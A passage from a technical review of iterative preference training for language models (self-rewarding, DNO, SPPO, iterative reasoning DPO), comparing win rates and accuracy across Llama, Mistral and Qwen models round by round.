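Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers, and $C$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. The gradient vanishes as the representations converge, provided $C$ does not grow to compensate. The proof treats answers as continuous, but text is discrete, so the proof is best read as an idealisation.

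Equally good responses can still be very different, as when two recipes for the same dish share hardly a sentence. Such a pair gives a large gradient, but the label is arbitrary, so training pushes the model towards an arbitrary choice of recipe. A loss of contrast can thus lead to very small updates or to large, useless ones.

Wang and colleagues tracked Llama 3.1 8B over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, using GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected answers from each round. The gap between the scores shrank about ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers became much more alike. Wang and colleagues describe this as a collapse of training, but the length-controlled win rate still rose from 13.3% after round one to 19.9% after round four.

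### Rejected answers from the past, chosen ones from the future

To restore the contrast, Wang and colleagues take the two halves of each pair from different models. One round works as follows.

1. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven answers, and the current model grades all 14.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The worst of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
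3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the current model grades the best of these above its own best answer, the new answer replaces the chosen one. The rejected answer stays the same.
5. The current model trains on the revised pairs, and the temporary model has served its purpose.

Each round of this method involves two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compare two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. The comparison does not include the compute used to generate and grade extra answers. The next table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as judge. All five models went through the same SFT.

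| Model | After SFT | Ordinary, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Temporal, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% | 20.5% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 33.1% | 35.6% | 30.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 19.8% | 21.7% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 27.9% | 34.0% |
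| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 26.2% | 25.5% | 32.1% | 30.6% |

The temporal method finished 8 points ahead on Llama 8B, 12 on Qwen and 5 on Mistral. On the 70B model its 3-point lead was within the noise, and on the 3B model neither method achieved much. Most of the benefit seems to come from the old rejected answers. When Wang and colleagues left out the future model and ran four rounds on Llama 8B, the win rate reached 25.7%.

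These models improved in quite different patterns under ordinary self-rewarding. Qwen gained 8 points in round one and almost nothing afterwards. Llama 8B kept improving, but more slowly, and Mistral made its largest gain in round three. Wang and colleagues say the procedure starts from pretrained models, so earlier preference tuning is not an obvious explanation for the differences. Pretraining could explain them, but these were single runs, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

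### A failing self-judge or answers that no longer differ

A self-rewarding model can stop improving because it no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, or because its answers no longer differ in quality. Its grades cluster in both cases, so they cannot be used to identify the cause.

Suppose the quality of a model's answers to one prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation $\omega$, and each grade equals the true quality plus independent random error with standard deviation $\tau$. If the self-judge picks the best and worst of seven answers, the average true difference between them is

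$$G = \frac{2.70\,\omega^2}{\sqrt{\omega^2+\tau^2}}.$$

With $\omega=\tau=1$, the gap $G$ is 1.91. If the answers differ only a third as much, it falls to 0.29, almost a sevenfold drop, because similar answers are also harder to rank. If the answers stayed the same, the self-judge's errors would have to become more than nine times as large to shrink the gap as much. The ninefold shrinkage on Llama 8B could therefore have come from a much smaller loss of variety. It could also reflect worse judging, because GPT-4o-mini scored only the pairs that the self-judge had picked. Scoring all seven answers to each prompt would have shown how much they still differed.

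Wu and colleagues isolated the self-judge by having successive versions grade answers from the same unchanged model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The average grade rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 after two rounds of judge training, although the answers were no better. This was largely due to the meta-judge, which chose between gradings. It favoured the one with the higher score 98% of the time in the second round, up from 63% in the first. Grades so close to the maximum leave little room to separate good answers from very good ones. The self-judge was still useful, however, since its agreement with GPT-4 held up. It had begun to award fractions such as 4.75, against its instructions, and averaging 11 grades per answer preserved small differences.

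Yuan and colleagues repeated their experiment without the grading examples in SFT, which left the model a poor judge from the start. It often failed to follow the required format, and the grades it did give were usually 4. The same number of prompts then yielded only 541 pairs for the first DPO round and 429 for the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main run. The model still improved, but far less than in the main run, and the gap widened in the second round.

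The more recent *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compares ways of picking DPO pairs for mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points when a strong outside model ranked the answers and by 1.5 with a self-judge, and fell by 0.1 with random scores. On GSM8K, the self-judge's ranking had a correlation of −0.2 with the strong model's. The choice of judge mattered less when the starting model was Qwen3-1.7B, which reached 84.1% accuracy with a self-judge and 84.4% with a 30B judge. These results show that a weak self-judge can limit what a round adds, but they do not show that self-judges get worse from round to round.

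Using a fixed annotator helps separate the effect of changes in the answers from the effect of changes in the judge. Wang and colleagues repeated their Llama 8B runs with AutoJ, a separate grading model that stayed the same throughout. With the 6B version of AutoJ, ordinary rounds added 7.6, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate, so gains can level off even without a self-judge that gets worse. A likely cause is that the answers being compared became more alike, but as answers improve, a fixed annotator can also end up scoring most of them near the top of its scale.

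Using old rejected answers raised Llama 8B's win rate while the model continued to judge itself, which is more direct evidence for loss of contrast. The evidence for the temporal method is weaker when AutoJ is the annotator. Its final length-controlled win rate beat that of ordinary self-rewarding by 1.4 points with the 6B version of AutoJ and by 0.3 points with the 13B version. Its raw win rate was over 6 points higher in both cases, so some of the apparent benefit may come from longer answers.

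DICE's fall of nearly 7 points in the third round suggests that the labels were consistently wrong or that training had gone too far. If the rewards had only stopped separating answers, or the answers had become equally good, the labels would have been close to random and the model should have stayed about where it was, as it did with random scores on mathematics. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that DICE's reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same data. But those pairs came from round one. Repeating the check on pairs from round three would show whether the reward had started scoring worse answers higher.

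## The same procedure run on Llama and Mistral

Tsai and colleagues ran Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, with the same prompts and the same outside annotator, GPT-4o, for both. When models grade their own answers, each has a different annotator, which makes comparisons between model families hard to interpret. Both models improved over three rounds, but which one improved more depends on how the gain is measured, as does the number of rounds that helped Mistral.

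### The theory behind DNO

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, designed the method for preferences that no single ranking can express. The reward for an answer is its chance of beating an answer from the current model:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t(\cdot|x)}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)\big].$$

An ideal round multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r_t/\beta}$ and rescales, as in RLHF, but the reward changes each round because the opponent changes. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a model that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model.

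The convergence proof covers a mixture of the models from all rounds, in which a randomly chosen model answers each prompt, but developers normally keep only the last model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the last model can circle the equilibrium without settling, much as in the oscillation result of Chen and colleagues. An exact round produces a model that beats its predecessor at least half the time, but the new model won't necessarily do better against a third model such as GPT-4o.

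In practice, DNO is the cycle of DPO rounds described in the opening section. GPT-4o's answer can serve as the good example when the model's own five answers are poor. New prompts in each round limit overfitting, and training again on earlier pairs should stop old faults from returning.

The wide rating gap required within each pair compensates for DPO treating the better answer as certain to win. In theory, the label for a pair should be $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the better and worse answers. If one answer beats the current model's answers 80% of the time and the other 30%, the label is $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$. Rosset and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards and keep only pairs with clearly different ratings, for which a label of 1 is closer to correct. It is unknown whether a two-point gap on a rubric is wide enough.

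### The original runs

Rosset and colleagues started from Orca-2.5, an SFT model built on the pretrained Mistral 7B v0.1. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra answers and rated the candidates. Three rounds on UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.8% to 22.6%. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge and the opponent in that benchmark.

A longer run used about 600,000 prompts split over six rounds. The table also includes MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for which GPT-4 scores the answers out of ten.

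| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 10.8% | 9.0% | 14.6% | 21.8% | 22.9% | 32.1% | 33.1% |
| Raw win rate | 7.0% | 10.7% | 16.9% | 26.7% | 29.1% | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| MT-Bench | 6.88 | 6.53 | 7.42 | 7.21 | 7.24 | 6.75 | 6.97 |

The length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose by only 1 point in round four, which could have looked like a plateau, but it rose by another 9 in round five. The MT-Bench score peaked in round two and ended close to where it started. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many questions, but the model that judged it was also their annotator.

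After three rounds, this run had used about five times as many prompts as the UltraFeedback run, but its length-controlled win rate was nearly the same. Using more prompts per round had evidently helped little by that point. The later improvement came with further rounds, each on new prompts.

To test whether the order of training also mattered, they pooled the pairs from all three UltraFeedback rounds, shuffled them and trained the original model on them in one pass. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate was 18.6%, compared with 22.6% for training in rounds, and the raw win rate was 18.3%, compared with 25.0%. MT-Bench results again went the other way, with 7.70 for the single pass and 7.48 for rounds. Both runs used the same pairs, so better data cannot explain the advantage of rounds on AlpacaEval.

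Resetting the reference may explain part of the difference, because three rounds with resets allow the model to move further than one pass tied to the original reference. By the formula for repeated ideal rounds, a fairer single pass would use a third of the $\beta$. The later answers also came from models that the one-pass run never produced, so they were off-policy for that run.

### Llama and Mistral, round by round

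Tsai and colleagues tested their models against GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4. These are the length-controlled win rates and average answer lengths.

| Model | Round | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Start | 31.7% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| | 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| | 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| | 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
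| Mistral 7B | Start | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| | 1 | 9.9% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
| | 2 | 13.6% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
| | 3 | 18.4% | 38.2% | 7,506 |

The runs date from the second half of 2024, and each model went through the procedure once. GPT-4o was teacher, annotator and judge throughout.

Llama made just over half of its total gain in round one against both GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613. For the same Mistral checkpoints, round one accounts for 77% of the gain against GPT-4-0613 but only 27% against GPT-4o, where the improvement looks steady. Tsai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Mistral may have become more like GPT-4o and that the judge treats this similarity differently when GPT-4o is the opponent.

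Answer length is another possible explanation. Tsai and colleagues tuned Mistral in three ways for three rounds each, which gives nine checkpoints. The four whose answers averaged fewer than 2,500 characters had length-controlled win rates of 10% to 13% against GPT-4o. Two checkpoints from different runs are both listed at 5,365 characters, possibly because of a copying error, and scored about 14%. The three above 7,500 characters scored 16% to 18%. Either the longer answers were better, or the length correction does not work properly at such lengths. Llama's improvement depends less on length, since one variant reached 46.0% with only 2,700 characters per answer.

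A simpler method, three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback's stored answers, also came close to some of these results for Llama. It reached 37.0% against GPT-4o, 2 points below the first round of DNO, and 66.4% against GPT-4-0613, above DNO's first two rounds. Stored answers were much less useful for Mistral, which reached 7.1% against GPT-4o and 23.3% against GPT-4-0613.

### What the annotator saw

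GPT-4o, which rated answers during training, scored the two starting models almost equally, although Llama's starting win rate on AlpacaEval was nearly five times as high as Mistral's. On the six-point rubric, Llama's first answers averaged 1.58 points below GPT-4o's own, and Mistral's averaged 1.55 below. By the start of round three, Llama's answers averaged 0.26 points above GPT-4o's, while Mistral's were still 0.53 below.

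Part of this discrepancy could come from different prompts or from how the models generated their answers. They sampled with some randomness in training but nearly always chose the most likely next token in evaluation. Llama's rejected answers in round one averaged only 1.68, compared with 2.60 for Mistral's, so Llama may have produced more very bad answers when sampling, and these would hardly have affected its benchmark score.

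As the models improved, fewer pairs met the required rating gap. New pairs fell from about 49,000 in round one to 21,000 in round three for Llama, and from 64,000 to 27,000 for Mistral. With replay at its maximum rate, slightly more than half of the training pairs in round three came from earlier rounds. A shortage of new pairs could partly explain a smaller gain in that round, and a developer could fix that shortage by using more prompts.

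### Weaker annotators and an extra SFT stage

Tsai and colleagues repeated the three rounds using larger open models instead of GPT-4o as the annotator. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct annotating, the Llama student's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose to 37.4%, 40.0% and 40.1% over the three rounds. Its gain was 62% of the gain with GPT-4o's annotations, and round three added only 0.1 points. With Mistral Large annotating, the Mistral student achieved 82% of the gain with GPT-4o's annotations and reached its best score in round one. Its win rate against GPT-4-0613 matched that of the student trained on GPT-4o's annotations.

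Changing the annotator therefore changed how many rounds seemed useful for both models, and the models' training histories cannot explain this. GPT-4o may simply have given better labels. But GPT-4o also judged the results, so the models trained on its labels may have kept improving their scores in later rounds by becoming more like it. Li, Sun and colleagues, whom Tsai and colleagues cite, found a strong bias of this kind when one model both generates the training data and judges the outcome, and a smaller bias when the two models only belong to the same family. The comparison is also incomplete because Tsai and colleagues did not record which model supplied the extra answers in the open-annotator runs.

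In another set of runs, they gave each instruct model additional SFT on highly rated UltraFeedback answers before starting DNO with GPT-4o.

| Model | Procedure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DNO only | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| | SFT, then DNO | 36.9% | 38.9% | 44.9% |
| Mistral 7B | DNO only | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| | SFT, then DNO | 10.2% | 11.4% | 12.6% |

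These are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o. The extra stage hardly changed Llama's final win rate. Mistral gained little after round one, and its win rate against GPT-4-0613 stayed roughly flat over the three rounds, at 30.8%, 29.3% and 30.6%.

This comparison varies the training history of a single model, so it is more informative than a comparison between model families. However, the difference in history is training to imitate older models' answers, not earlier preference tuning. The two Mistral runs also used somewhat different configurations, and by round three the run with extra SFT wrote answers about a quarter as long.

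### Ablations on Llama

Tsai and colleagues removed or changed parts of the procedure one at a time to find out which ones matter. They did this only for Llama, so Mistral might respond differently. All win rates below are against GPT-4o after three rounds.

| Variant | Length-controlled | Raw | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No answers from GPT-4o | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
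| GPT-4o's answer always chosen | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No replay, starting after extra SFT | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The last variant has a fairer comparison in the run with both SFT and replay, which reached 44.9% length-controlled and 45.1% raw.

Every component makes a large difference to the length-controlled scores. Always choosing GPT-4o's answer, for instance, mislabels the growing number of pairs in which Llama's answer is better. But the raw scores hardly change, apart from drops of 3 to 4 points in the last two comparisons. The length correction normally lowers the score of a model that writes long answers. Here it raised the score of the run with the longest answers by 2 points and lowered the scores of the three variants with the shortest answers by 4 to 7 points. The components' apparent benefits may therefore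 come largely from the correction.

Other choices made little difference. Sampling one, three, five or seven answers per prompt gave final win rates between 43.9% and 46.0%. Raising the required rating gap from one point to five cut the number of training pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, yet the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, so many of the pairs seem to have been redundant. These runs used a separate pipeline with a limit on training steps, so their lower scores are not comparable with the table.

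Tsai and colleagues did not include a control that trained for one round on GPT-4o-rated pairs with the same total budget as three rounds. Without it, the ablations cannot separate the benefit of new answers from the benefit of more training. Chance may also have affected the results. The full procedure reached a raw win rate of 41.8% in the ablations and 48.3% in the main run, though the configurations differed slightly.

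### Which model improved more?

Against GPT-4o, Llama's length-controlled win rate rose by 13.6 points from about 32%, and Mistral's rose by 11.7 points from about 7%. Because Mistral started much lower, its win rate nearly tripled, while Llama's rose by less than half.

Log-odds offer another scale. For a win rate $p$, they are $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so the two gains are

$$\text{Llama: } \log\frac{0.453}{0.547}-\log\frac{0.317}{0.683}=0.58, \qquad \text{Mistral: } \log\frac{0.184}{0.816}-\log\frac{0.068}{0.932}=1.14.$$

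Mistral improved about twice as much as Llama on this scale, gaining 1.14 compared with 0.58. With Llama's gain, Mistral would have risen from 6.8% to only 11.5%. With Mistral's gain, Llama would have risen from 31.7% to 59%.

One reason to prefer log-odds is that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a win equal the difference in quality between the two models. A fixed improvement in quality therefore adds the same amount from any starting point. An ideal round with a two-valued reward also adds a constant to the log-odds. The gains over three rounds show that the choice of measure matters too.

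| Win rate | Llama, points | Mistral, points | Llama, log-odds | Mistral, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | 13.6 | 11.7 | 0.58 | 1.14 |
| Raw, against GPT-4o | 12.8 | 13.1 | 0.53 | 1.37 |
| Length-controlled, against GPT-4-0613 | 20.5 | 19.8 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Raw, against GPT-4-0613 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 0.58 | 0.98 |

In percentage points, each model leads on two of the four measures. In log-odds, Mistral leads on all four, by 0.14 to 0.84.

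The table also allows a rough check of the Bradley–Terry argument. If quality were a single number, changing the opponent would shift a model's log-odds by the same amount before and after training, so the gain in log-odds would be the same against either opponent. Llama's length-controlled gain was 0.58 against one opponent and 0.87 against the other. Averaging over easy and hard prompts can distort log-odds, and evaluation noise adds to the difference. Still, log-odds don't measure quality any more directly than percentage points do.

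The share of the gain made in each round may be more useful than the total for deciding when to stop. Llama's first round accounts for about 55% of its length-controlled gain against GPT-4o, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. Mistral's first round accounts for 27% of its gain in points and 37% in log-odds. Mistral's gains by round are 3.2, 3.7 and 4.8 points, or 0.42, 0.36 and 0.36 in log-odds, so the apparent acceleration in points is mostly an effect of the scale.

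### Three rounds with a small outside annotator

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, also ran three rounds on a Mistral and a Llama model (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct), but they used different models as annotator and judge. The annotator was PairRM, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters trained on human preferences. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which compared the trained models' answers with its own. The training data contained no answers from a stronger model.

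In each round, the current model wrote five answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts. PairRM compared them, and the best and worst became a training pair. The method, SPPO, aims at the same equilibrium as DNO but uses a different loss. When one answer clearly wins, a simplified form of the loss is

$$\big(\beta s_w-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(\beta s_l+\tfrac12\big)^2,$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the changes in the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, as in the DPO loss. In the opening section's example, the DPO loss was the same for outcome A, in which the chosen answer became more likely, and outcome B, in which it became less likely. This loss is 0.08 for A and 0.98 for B. SPPO therefore pushes the chosen answer up directly, not just relative to the rejected one.

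The procedure's numerical targets are less meaningful. Wu, Sun and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so an answer that wins 90% of its comparisons should gain 400 in log-probability. But an answer that starts at −200 can gain at most 200, because log-probability cannot exceed zero. Training can move such an answer toward its target but cannot reach it, so the convergence proof, which assumes that each round can meet its target, does not apply.

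Wu, Sun and colleagues also ran DPO and IPO in rounds on Mistral, with the same prompts and annotator. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Round | Mistral, SPPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, IPO | Llama, SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 24.2% | 21.1% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 22.3% | 20.1% | 38.8% |

All three methods gave Mistral similar results in the first round. After that, SPPO kept improving while DPO stalled and IPO declined. Each later SPPO gain was small, but the raw win rate rose by 7.5 points from round one to round three, more than evaluation noise would normally produce. So the same starting model can gain from one round or from three, depending on the loss.

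It is harder to tell how much of this is due to SPPO itself. Snorkel, a company whose recipe Wu, Sun and colleagues followed, had also run three rounds of DPO from the same Mistral model with PairRM. Its released model scored 26.4% length-controlled and 30.2% raw, compared with 22.3% and 23.4% for the study's own DPO run. SPPO's final raw score of 31.0% is barely above Snorkel's. The raw scores of the two DPO implementations differed by 6.8 points, almost as much as the 7.6 points between SPPO and DPO within the study.

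Results for repeated DPO also vary between benchmarks. In *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), the same Mistral model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.64 to 7.63, 7.52 and 7.43 over three rounds of DPO. In Wu, Sun and colleagues' runs, it fell from 7.51 to 7.02 in the first round, then rose slightly to 7.06 and 7.09. In *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), DPO raised an instruct model's length-controlled win rate from 33.4% to 40.0%, 42.2% and 42.4%. The second round also raised the score on Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, from 31.6% to 37.8%, although its win-rate gain alone looks like noise. Only the third round added almost nothing on both benchmarks.

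Gains in chat also came with some loss in mathematics. On GSM8K, Mistral fell from 41.9% to 32.3% over three rounds of DPO but scored 42.7% after SPPO, and Llama fell only from 75.9% to 74.9%. Rosset and colleagues saw a drop from 63.5% to 54.2% with DNO.

With SPPO, Llama gained more than Mistral in both points (15.9 against 11.4) and log-odds (0.76 against 0.66). Mistral again started with the lower score, but the larger log-odds gain it had shown with DNO did not recur.

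### What else differs between the families

The two studies used different versions of both models. The DNO study used Mistral 0.1 and Llama 3.1, while the SPPO study used Mistral 0.2 and Llama 3. A difference in results between Llama and Mistral may therefore be due to the particular releases tested.

The scale problem makes gains hard to compare between models with different starting scores. The starting score also affects what a model learns from. In round one of DNO, GPT-4o's answer was the chosen one in about two-thirds of Mistral's pairs but half of Llama's. Llama therefore learned more than Mistral did from differences among its own answers, and less from GPT-4o's.

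Training settings may suit one model better than another. Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates. They also ran SPPO on Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's length-controlled win rate ended at 31.3%, just below where it started. Wu, Sun and colleagues had gained 15.9 points with the same method on Llama 3 8B. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusions from their own result because they had tuned the method so little, but it shows how easily the effect of poor settings could be mistaken for a model's inability to improve further.

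The models also differed in their earlier tuning. Llama 3.1 kept improving under DNO even after six rounds of tuning by Meta, and the Llama 3 model, which Meta had also tuned, kept improving under SPPO. These results are evidence against the idea that a model has little to gain after a lot of preference tuning, but neither study compared them with results from a Llama model without that earlier tuning.

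The judge may also favour one family's style. Under DNO, Llama's answers stayed at moderate length while Mistral's grew more than fivefold, so length was much harder to correct for with Mistral.

Adding a third model family does not remove these problems. The self-rewarding experiments of Wang and colleagues, described in the previous section, come closest to a broad test, with four ordinary rounds on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models after the same SFT. Mistral 7B gained 12.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B gained 11.2, but Llama gained slightly more in log-odds, at 0.96 against 0.86. On both scales, the order of the two models is the reverse of the DNO result. Each model was its own annotator, so it could fall behind because it judged responses poorly as well as because it had a limited capacity to improve.

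## Mathematics and reasoning tasks: rounds scored by correct answers

On mathematics problems with known answers, a program can label the pairs by comparing each solution's final answer with the correct one. The program applies the same standard to every model in every round, regardless of a solution's length or style. Poor judging therefore cannot explain why one model stops improving before another. Gains still shrink with repetition, partly because a problem is useful only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails.

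### How many problems yield a pair

The current model writes several solutions to each problem. The program sorts them into correct and incorrect solutions, and each preference pair contains one of each. A problem yields no pair if all its solutions are correct or all are wrong.

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ at each attempt, and it makes eight independent attempts. All eight succeed with probability $p^8$ and all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, so the chance of getting at least one pair is

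$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

The table compares this with the chance for 30 attempts.

| Chance of solving the problem | Variance $p(1-p)$ | Pair from 8 attempts | Pair from 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 34% | 79% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.010 | 8% | 26% |

With two attempts, the formula reduces to $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance that sets the gain from an ideal round. Extra attempts help most on problems where $p$ is near 0 or 1, but they require more compute.

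The chance of getting a pair, one correct solution and one incorrect, is the same whether the model solves a problem 1% or 99% of the time. Training can add up to 99 points on the harder problem but at most one on the easier. However, on the harder problem, training may have to rely on a single correct solution, which could be right by luck.

The supply of pairs falls as the model improves. If every problem starts at 50% and each round multiplies the odds of success by 2.72, as in the earlier two-answer example, accuracy rises to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over four rounds. With eight attempts per problem, the share of problems that yield a pair falls slowly at first, from 99% in round one to 92% in round two, then faster, to 64%, 32% and 14% in rounds three to five. Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so some problems yield no pairs even in the first round.

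### Four rounds on Llama 2 70B

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran this procedure on Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems in every round. The latest model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and they formed up to ten pairs per problem. They added the human-written solution to the correct group, so a problem could drop out only when the model made no mistakes or the solutions were too long. Training continued from the latest model, which also became the new reference.

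They ran three rounds in much the same way on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table gives pass@1.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | – |
| MATH | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | – |

Two-thirds of the GSM8K gain came in round one. With 1,319 test problems, the difference between two later rounds has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the second gain is clear, the third is borderline and the fourth is indistinguishable from noise. The gains also shrink in log-odds (0.77, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.03), so the percentage scale does not explain the slowdown.

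The number of ARC pairs fell from about 20,000 in round one to 11,000 and then 5,000, because for many questions the model no longer gave any wrong answers. On GSM8K the number stayed between 55,000 and 60,000 despite a similar shortage, because Pang and colleagues reused solutions when either the correct or the incorrect ones ran out. A problem with a single wrong solution could still yield ten pairs, all with the same rejected answer. For rounds three and four they also raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, to try to get enough wrong answers.

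MATH still supplied about 75,000 pairs per round, but its gains shrank too, so the number of pairs alone does not explain the slowdown there. Pang and colleagues suspect that reusing the same problems every round limits how much the model can learn.

They also ran a control that the DNO study lacked, a single round with twice as many pairs. It reached 74.8% on GSM8K, compared with 78.0% for two rounds. The 3.2-point difference is about twice its standard error and supports updating the model between rounds, but the comparison was not quite even. They doubled the number of pairs formed per problem, so the single round probably reused the same 30 solutions, whereas the second of the two rounds had 30 new ones.

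Llama-2-70B-Chat gained 17.5 points in its first mathematics round, even after Meta's repeated tuning for helpfulness and safety. This suggests that tuning for one reward can leave room for gains from another, but the evidence is indirect because there was no run from the base model. Learning the required answer format probably accounts for little of the gain, because the base Llama 2 70B scored 56.8% with eight worked examples in its prompt, about the same as the chat model's starting score.

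### The added likelihood term

For these runs, Pang and colleagues added a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(z) \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}.$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the correct solution, and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, weights the new term. The term is the ordinary SFT loss, so it rewards the model for making the correct solution more likely.

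The new term distinguishes between outcomes A and B in the opening section's example, which have the same DPO loss. If the chosen answer has 20 tokens, it adds 1.85 in A and 2.10 in B, so the total loss is lower in A, where the chosen answer becomes more likely.

The next table compares one round of training with each part of the loss, starting from the same chat model.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
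|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On all three tests, the combined gain is close to or slightly above the sum of the separate gains. During training on GSM8K, SFT alone made both correct and incorrect solutions more likely, and DPO alone made correct solutions less likely. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

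Plain DPO did not improve accuracy on MATH, so a developer who stopped there might have concluded that the model could not improve further. However, Pang and colleagues ran plain DPO for only one round, so it is unclear whether the extra term makes more rounds worthwhile or only makes each round more effective.

### Weak and strong starting models

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) compared repeated SFT and repeated DPO on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each model first went through SFT on the training set's own solutions, then through up to four more rounds, writing 50 solutions per problem in each. One procedure used SFT on the model's correct solutions only, another used DPO on pairs of solutions, and a third alternated between the two. The table shows the best score from any round.

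| Test | Model | After first SFT | Repeated SFT | Repeated DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 41.6% | 53.9% | 48.5% | 52.9% |
| | Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| MATH | Llama 2 7B | 5.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| | Mistral 7B | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 18.7% | 15.7% | 17.7% |

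The tests also included CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and MBPP (short programming tasks). Accuracy usually rose for several rounds, then levelled off or dipped slightly after the fourth or fifth, counting the initial supervised fine-tuning as round one.

Wu, Li and Liu conclude that models that already do well on a task after the first SFT gain more from DPO than from further SFT, while weak models gain little from DPO. The results are consistent with using this as a rule for choosing between the two methods. DPO did better than repeated SFT for all three models on CommonsenseQA and MBPP and for the two stronger ones on GSM8K. Repeated SFT did better in the other four cases, though by only 0.1 points for Mistral on MATH. The one-round results for Llama 2 70B are similar, with SFT well ahead on MATH, where the model was weak, and DPO ahead on ARC, where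 it was strong.

On GSM8K, repeated DPO helped the mid-strength model most. It added 6.9 points for Llama 2, 9.2 for Mistral and 4.6 for Llama 3, which had started highest. The variance rule predicts this peak in the middle, because a model that usually succeeds has few mistakes left to correct. With repeated SFT, the weakest model gained most, with increases of 12.3 points for Llama 2, 7.1 for Mistral and 2.7 for Llama 3.

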